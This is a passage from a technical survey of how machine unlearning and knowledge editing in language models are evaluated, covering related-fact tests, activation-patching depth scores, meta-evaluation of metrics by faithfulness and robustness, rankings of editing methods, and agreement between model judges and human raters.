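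*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) tests related knowledge with questions about facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense relations. One example is the fact that Einstein won the Nobel Prize. An evaluator could ask which prize he won, what award he was honoured with, or which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize. The methods train only on the first, direct question, so the other two show how far the forgetting extends.

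The Knowledge Connectivity Score is the average ROUGE score on paraphrases, reversed questions and chains of two or three steps. A larger drop after unlearning counts as deeper forgetting. Dahal and colleagues also report each kind of question separately, as 1 minus ROUGE, so that higher values mean more forgetting. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and facts from Wikidata, the results included:

| Method | Direct | Paraphrased | Reversed | Chain |
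|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 |
| Instruction to refuse | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.679 | 0.950 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 |

After NPO, the model did badly on the direct questions but still answered most of the reversed ones. Its connectivity score fell by 0.18, compared with 0.52 for NEDS, Dahal and colleagues' method. The difference depends on the model, since NPO scored 0.998 on chains with Mistral-7B. That score should be compared with the 0.582 that Mistral scored on them before unlearning.

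The main weakness of this approach is that the instruction to refuse gets results close to those of NEDS, even though it is only a sentence in the prompt. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so all the knowledge must still be there. Dahal and colleagues conclude that NEDS, by contrast, removes the knowledge, because the model refused 72 percent of the time with the instruction and never after NEDS. But a model can also hide an answer by giving a wrong one. In a separate measurement, the model still gave the tokens of the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.79 after NEDS, compared with 0.94 before, which is hard to explain if the knowledge had been removed.

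Testing a model on related facts also requires deciding which of them it should forget. *Position* asks whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France must also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. A retrained model's behaviour would answer this, but a developer who only wants to withhold a fact has to decide which related facts to withhold with it.

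### Copying internal states between models

Questions reveal only what appears in the model's answers, so some researchers examine its internal states. The model represents each token as a hidden state, which changes from layer to layer, and the final state determines the prediction. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an earlier state to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. If the supposedly forgotten answer appears in a middle layer but not in the output, the model has probably suppressed it. If the answer doesn't appear in a middle layer, the knowledge may still be there, because unlearning may change how the model represents a fact so that the output step can't decode it but later layers can still use it.

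Activation patching copies hidden states from one model run into another and measures how the prediction changes. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use it to calculate an unlearning depth score. They work with the original model, which knows the forget set, the retrained reference, which doesn't, and the unlearned model. For each question in the forget set, the procedure is:

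1. Give the original model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability of the words that carry the fact, such as "historical fiction".
2. Repeat the run, but at one layer replace the hidden states from which the model predicts those words with the reference's states. The log-probability falls by $r_\ell$, because the reference's states lack the fact. Do this for each layer $\ell$, and keep the layers where the fall is greater than 0.05.
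3. Do the same with the unlearned model's states, and record the fall $u_\ell$.
4. Compare the falls over the layers that were kept.

The score for a question is:

$$\text{Depth}=\frac{\sum_\ell \min\left(\max(u_\ell,0),\,r_\ell\right)}{\sum_\ell r_\ell}$$

If the unlearned model's states still contain the fact, the original model can predict the answer from them, so both $u_\ell$ and the score are near 0. If the states are as uninformative as the reference's, the score is 1. The evaluator then averages the score over all questions.

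In one example, Lee and colleagues examined a model that had learned through preference training to reply "I don't know". For the words "historical fiction", five of its layers gave these results:

| Layer | Fall with the reference's states | Fall with the unlearned model's states |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 |

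The negative value counts as 0, so these layers give 0.862/4.249, or about 0.20. The score over all the layers is 0.21, which means most of the fact was still recoverable. The logit lens score for the same model and words was 0.80, which wrongly indicated that the fact was largely gone.

The depth score also gives sensible results on models whose training data is known. Among Llama models with 1 billion parameters, one trained on the whole forget set scored 0.002, and one trained on only half of it scored 0.496. In a comparison of 20 metrics, the depth score was the best at separating models trained with the forget set from models trained without it, with an AUC of 0.971 compared with 0.947 for the truth ratio. It was also the most stable metric when Lee and colleagues altered the models afterwards. A threshold of 0.77 best separated the two groups.

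Few unlearning methods reach that threshold. At the best settings for each method, chosen without regard to depth, NPO scored 0.62 and gradient difference 0.52. Only two of the eight methods scored above 0.77. One of them, UNDIAL, scored highest at 0.87 but did very badly on membership inference, so an attacker may still be able to detect the data even when the depth score is good.

Ordinary training on "I don't know" removed the least knowledge. One model trained this way had an average depth of 0.08. It scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions, which made up only 21 of the 361, and at most 0.05 on names, book titles and other details. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" can deny a "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so the training changes only the output.

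These results are the best evidence that a model can score low on answers while its knowledge is intact, but they come from TOFU and mainly from a very small model. The formula also scores a damaged model the same as a perfectly unlearned one, because it ignores any fall beyond the reference's. Without a reference, an evaluator can use the third step alone. This ranked 150 models in almost the same order as the full method, but the scores have no fixed scale and can't show whether a model has forgotten enough.

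Internal traces can be misleading without a baseline. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined image classifiers that were supposed to forget one class, such as birds. Most of the 12 unlearning methods left usable bird features in the middle layers, but so did retraining without pictures of birds. The retrained classifier had started from a model already trained on a huge collection of images, which is probably where the features came from. Finding them therefore doesn't show that the deleted pictures still had an influence.

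### When withholding is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the knowledge is still inside the model. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant to suppress it. The first group includes gradient ascent and its variants, such as NPO. The second includes refusal training, RMU, instructions in the prompt and filters on the output. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while control over the output may be enough for harmful knowledge.

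A method's purpose doesn't reliably predict its effect. RMU (0.67) and refusal training with preference optimization (0.69) had higher depth scores than NPO (0.62), although of the three only NPO is meant to remove knowledge. Ren and colleagues themselves discuss evidence that many removal methods work like suppression. *Position* classifies gradient ascent and NPO as suppression methods because they lower the probability of chosen answers and don't guarantee a match with a retrained model.

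*Position* agrees that withholding an answer is often enough if the goal is only to control what the model tells users. However, suppressed knowledge can return after later changes to the model. This matters less for a developer who keeps control of the weights than for one who publishes them.

Removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that the model will never produce it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of a model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, which might still produce something that resembles him because generative models combine what they have learned in new ways. Someone who asks a company to delete personal data under European law may not be asking for any limit on the model's outputs, though how that law applies to trained models is still in dispute. Bogen and colleagues also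 consider suppressing outputs necessarily imperfect, since no filter can cover everything that people will do with them.

A claim that a model has lost a dangerous ability needs more evidence than low accuracy on a test. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that after unlearning with NPO, a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions stayed at 26 percent, about the level of guessing, however many replies they sampled. When they added a fifth option for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time, and when it had to write freely, it produced gibberish. The model could no longer answer properly, so its low accuracy is weak evidence that it had selectively lost hazardous knowledge.

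Developers should state which of these claims they are making, because each calls for a different reference and different tests:

| Claim | Reference | Tests | Insufficient alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data is deleted: the model behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set | A model retrained without the forget set, or a stated substitute | Distance from the reference in answers and probabilities; membership inference; new tasks that use abilities gained from the data; unlearning depth | Low ROUGE, low accuracy or frequent refusals |
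| The fact is withheld: users can't get it by asking | A written rule on what to withhold; the original model for everything else | Paraphrases, reversed questions and chains; many replies at the settings in use; a judge that recognizes rewordings; harmless questions on the same subject | One reply to each original question |
| The capability is reduced: the model does worse at a defined kind of task | The original model and a limit set in advance | New tasks in several formats, including free writing; performance in neighbouring fields | Multiple-choice accuracy near chance |

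## Checking whether a metric measures what it claims

After choosing a claim and a set of tests, an evaluator still needs evidence that the scores reflect what the model knows. Meta-evaluation provides this evidence by applying a metric to models whose state researchers already know. In unlearning, these are models that did or did not train on the forget set. Editing researchers have relied more on comparing metrics with each other and with human judgement, although *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* varied a setting with a known effect.

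### Faithfulness: telling two groups of models apart

Dorna and colleagues built 60 models from a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They trained half on the facts about the 20 TOFU authors in the forget set and the other half without those facts.

A metric could separate these groups for the wrong reason, for example by reacting to the exact wording of the training answers. Dorna and colleagues therefore varied the training data. The models with the knowledge were trained on the original questions and answers, paraphrased answers, or long biographies of the authors. The models without it were trained on the retain set alone, the retain set plus the forget set's questions with wrong answers, or the retain set plus biographies of real celebrities. The researchers used five learning rates and two stopping points for each of the six datasets, which produced 60 models.

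Faithfulness is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the measure that also scores membership inference attacks. Suppose a metric gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three models with the knowledge, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three without it. The evaluator sets a threshold above which a model counts as having the knowledge, then lowers it step by step:

| Threshold | Models with the knowledge above it | Models without the knowledge above it |
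|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the middle column on the vertical axis against the last column on the horizontal axis. Its height is 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/9, or about 0.89. Counting pairs gives the same number. Of the nine pairs with one model from each group, the model with the knowledge scores higher in eight, and in the ninth it scores 0.4 against 0.5.

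The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a metric that gave 0.51 to every model with the knowledge and 0.50 to every other model would get a perfect 1. None of the 60 models knows only half the forget set, although many unlearned models probably do.

### Robustness: changing the model and measuring again

Dorna and colleagues then took about 400 models unlearned with eight methods and changed them in two ways. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, here with 4 bits each. It adds no information about the authors, so if a metric finds more knowledge afterwards, it probably missed some before. Relearning trains the model on the forget set again for one pass. That does add information, so the retrained reference gets the same treatment for comparison. The two scores are:

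$$Q=\min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\right),\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{reference}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\,1\right)$$

Here, $m$ and $m'$ are the metric's values before and after quantization, with higher values meaning more knowledge, and $\Delta$ is the rise after relearning. (The paper swaps the labels "before" and "after" in the first formula, but its description requires this version.) If quantization raises a score from 0.2 to 0.5, $Q$ is 0.4. If relearning raises the reference's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, $R$ is also 0.4, because the unlearned model recovered the facts faster than the reference, which was learning them for the first time.

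The test leaves out models that lost more than 20 percent of their utility and models that the metric still rates as having the knowledge. The set of models therefore differs somewhat between metrics.

Robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness. The results for 7 of the 12 metrics were:

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
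|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference by loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference by Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

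Extraction strength ranks first overall. The truth ratio separates the two groups best, but after relearning it often rises much faster for unlearned models than for the reference. Loss-based membership inference is almost as faithful but changes a lot after quantization. Min-K++, an attack based on a text's least probable tokens, ranks last.

The overall score rates metrics that barely separate the groups too highly. A metric that gave every model the same value would have a faithfulness of 0.5, the level of chance. If we count its lack of change as perfect robustness, its overall score would be 0.67, higher than the scores of the last two metrics in the table. Rescaling faithfulness so that chance counts as 0 fixes this. Extraction strength still ranks first after rescaling, but the probability of a paraphrased answer drops from joint third to about last of the 12.

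A low robustness score is also open to interpretation. If a model gives none of the answers before quantization and half of them afterwards, ROUGE measured its output correctly both times. The metric failed only if someone used it as evidence that the knowledge was gone.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some relearning tests also put so much new information into the model that they teach it the forgotten material again. They recommend adding as little as possible. A full pass through 400 questions and answers adds a lot. Comparison with the reference corrects for this, but only where a reference exists.

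### The ranking of metrics changes with the test

Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, and objected to the formulas for $Q$ and $R$ because they penalize only increases. Quantization can damage a model's writing, which lowers ROUGE whether or not the model still has the knowledge. If ROUGE falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the original formula gives a perfect 1. Their replacement penalizes changes in both directions:

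$$Q=1-\frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|}$$

In the example, $Q$ is now 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. They changed $R$ in the same way. Their own depth score ranked first under the new formulas, with an overall score of 0.95.

*Open-MMUnlearning* ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images as well as text. The overall scores for metrics that appear in all three tests include:

| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | *Open-MMUnlearning* |
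|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Membership inference by loss | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Membership inference by Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

ROUGE does worst of these five metrics in one test and best in another. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, only BLEU, which also measures word overlap, did better than ROUGE. The two tests use different models, data and procedures, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

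In the test by Lee and colleagues, extraction strength scored 0.88, the highest of any metric that uses only the model's output. That makes it the safest choice among such metrics for small text models trained on TOFU. *Open-MMUnlearning* did not include it, so the result may not hold for other kinds of model.

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, accuracy on classification questions scored 0.95 for robustness but only 0.60 for faithfulness. A metric that barely depends on what a model knows will also change little when the model is modified, so high robustness is weak evidence of a good metric unless faithfulness is also high.

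### Ranking editing methods with different scores

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, tested whether the choice of metric changes which editing method looks best. They compared MEMIT, LoRA and two methods that put edits into the prompt. One of the prompt methods includes every edit in the batch, and the other retrieves the four that seem closest to the question. They used GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL, with 2,048 examples from each of four datasets. The accuracies for GPT-J on CounterFact, with 16 edits at a time, were:

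| Method | Token matching | Comparison of two candidates | Answer appears in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits in the prompt | 39.1% | 79.4% | 51.1% |
| Retrieved edits in the prompt | 36.5% | 80.0% | 50.5% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| MEMIT | 31.2% | 86.6% | 46.2% |
| Unedited model | 9.5% | 61.4% | 20.0% |

CounterFact is usually scored by comparing two candidate answers, and MEMIT is the best method by that measure. But it is the worst under token matching and third when the model writes freely.

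The unedited GPT-J scored 54.3 percent on RippleEdits when scored by its generated text, higher than any of the edited versions. The dataset is designed so that the unedited model answers all the preservation questions correctly, so a method that changes nothing can score well on an average over all the questions.

The ranking of methods also depends on the number of edits, so the best choice for ten corrections may not be the best for 2,000. Pohl and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 2,048 edits. Putting all the edits into the prompt worked well for small batches, but on ZsRE and CounterFact accuracy fell sharply above 64 edits because the rest no longer fit in the prompt. MEMIT lost less accuracy as batches grew.

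### When a matching string is the wrong answer

Checking whether the expected answer appears in the generated text can count wrong answers as correct, even though it seems safer than token matching. In one example from Pohl and colleagues, the prompt was about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and, several sentences later, that he was born in Rome. The program counted the birthplace as correct.

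To see how often this happens, they checked 200 examples by hand, including 150 chosen because at least one method produced its first match only in the second half of a 64-token text. False matches became more common once the text was longer than about 30 tokens. The program rarely missed correct answers when the model had written at least 10 tokens. A limit of 20 tokens, as in RippleEdits, therefore looks reasonable, but accepting a match anywhere in a long reply does not.

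Two judge models also marked the same examples, with texts of 24 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the human marks 90 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 88 to 92 percent for string matching and 63 to 76 percent for Mistral-7B. A weak judge can thus be much worse than string matching, and the stronger judge's advantage is too small to be certain with 200 examples.

### Short answers and long texts

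However short answers are scored, they may not show how an edited model writes at length. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. Edited models wrote one article about the subject of an edit and another about a closely related subject. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second article would be about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where the tower stands. Classifiers trained mainly on ratings from GPT-4 then scored the articles from 1 to 7 on whether they reflected the edit, kept other facts unchanged and avoided contradictions.

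These ratings correlated only weakly with the usual scores for efficacy, generalization, locality and portability. Ratings for whether an article reflected the edit correlated with the short-answer scores at only 0.10 to 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Ratings for whether other facts stayed unchanged had correlations close to zero. The articles show how an edit can pass a short test and still go wrong. After MEMIT changed the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, the model invented a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s.

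A weak correlation can also mean that the new ratings are unreliable. The raters, all computer science students, often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If we treat that figure as the reliability of the ratings, noise would shrink a correlation to about 0.59 (√0.35) of its true size. The measured correlation of 0.17 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.29, which is still weak, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

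Agreement was much higher, at about 0.65, when Rosati and colleagues themselves judged whether an article supported or contradicted one specific statement. Narrow questions seem to produce more reliable judgments than general ratings of quality, though the researchers also knew the task better than the students did.

### Do model judges agree with people?

Later studies mostly report that model judges agree well with people. Yang and colleagues chose a model judge for the Mirage study after finding that it matched human marks better than exact match did. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduced the unlearning method JensUn, compared metrics with human marks on 360 queries. ROUGE matched them poorly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matched them almost perfectly. Replacing ROUGE with this judge changed the ranking of methods on RWKU. In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal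 Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), five experts checked 1,080 items, and their scores correlated strongly with the model judge's.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) provides the clearest figures, though for deletion from an AI agent's stored notes and not from a model's weights. One annotator, who could not see the judge's verdicts, agreed with 98 of 100. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

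$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so here $\kappa$ is (0.98 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.96. Correcting for chance matters a great deal after unlearning, because most replies then reveal nothing. If 95 of 100 replies are harmless, a judge that labels every reply harmless agrees with people 95 percent of the time, but its $\kappa$ is 0.

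Even a good judge can give misleading scores when leaks are rare. If it catches every leak but also flags 2 percent of harmless replies, it would give a model that leaks 1 percent of the answers a score of about 3 percent. *MLUBench* (2026) shows a similar gap. Its ten GPT-4o scores differ from the human scores by only 3 percentage points on average, but one of them is 7 percent where the human score is 1 percent.

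Some papers compare model judges only with each other. In *REDaCT* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same label to 94 of 100 replies to TOFU questions. In *GRACE* (2026), an unlearning paper unrelated to the editing method of that name, three judges agreed well on five of six qualities but only moderately on the sixth. Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but similar models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

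### Invented facts and tuned scores

The models in these tests learned the forget set in an unusual way. Dorna and colleagues, for example, trained theirs on facts about TOFU's fictional authors for five or ten passes after pretraining. In pretraining, a real fact appears in many documents, in different wordings and beside related facts, so a model may store it differently. A metric that detects knowledge learned in the later training could therefore miss knowledge learned in pretraining. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may not reflect how models realistically learn or unlearn.

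*Unlearning That Lasts* uses facts from pretraining instead. Its dataset covers five little-known historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. This makes the test more realistic but leaves it without a control model, since nobody has an otherwise identical model that never read about Krakatoa. The paper partly compensates by testing for specific names, dates and places, which an uninformed model could rarely guess. Evidence from both kinds of test would be more convincing than either alone.

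A metric can also become less useful once researchers optimize for it. Extraction strength does well in meta-evaluation, but a developer could lower a model's score just by training it to rephrase its answers. The meta-evaluation doesn't rule this out, because the models it tested came from methods that weren't designed to lower the score this way.

Choosing settings by a metric has the same effect, but milder. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trials for each unlearning method and selected models by their memorization and utility scores, which also count towards the final ranking. *Open-MMUnlearning* chose its models using the same forgetting and utility scores that it reports. If 27 settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would look about 0.04 better than it was. Dorna and colleagues did not use privacy scores for selection,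 and *Open-MMUnlearning* did not use robustness scores, so this objection applies less to those results.

### Before adopting a metric

1. Write down the claim that the metric should support.
2. Run the metric on models that have the knowledge and models that lack it, preferably of the same type and size as the model in question. Dorna and colleagues have published more than 450 models for this purpose. Include some with partial knowledge, and report the AUC together with the actual scores.
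3. If the claim is about removal, quantize the model and measure again. Report changes in both directions, and read some of the replies to see whether the model can still write.
4. Compare the candidate methods with a second kind of metric and with the number of edits or deletions expected in use. If the ranking changes, publish both rankings.
5. Check a judge model against several people on a sample with plenty of both verdicts, and report its false alarms and missed leaks separately. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human annotators.
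6. Keep at least one metric and one set of questions out of training and tuning, and use them only for the final evaluation.
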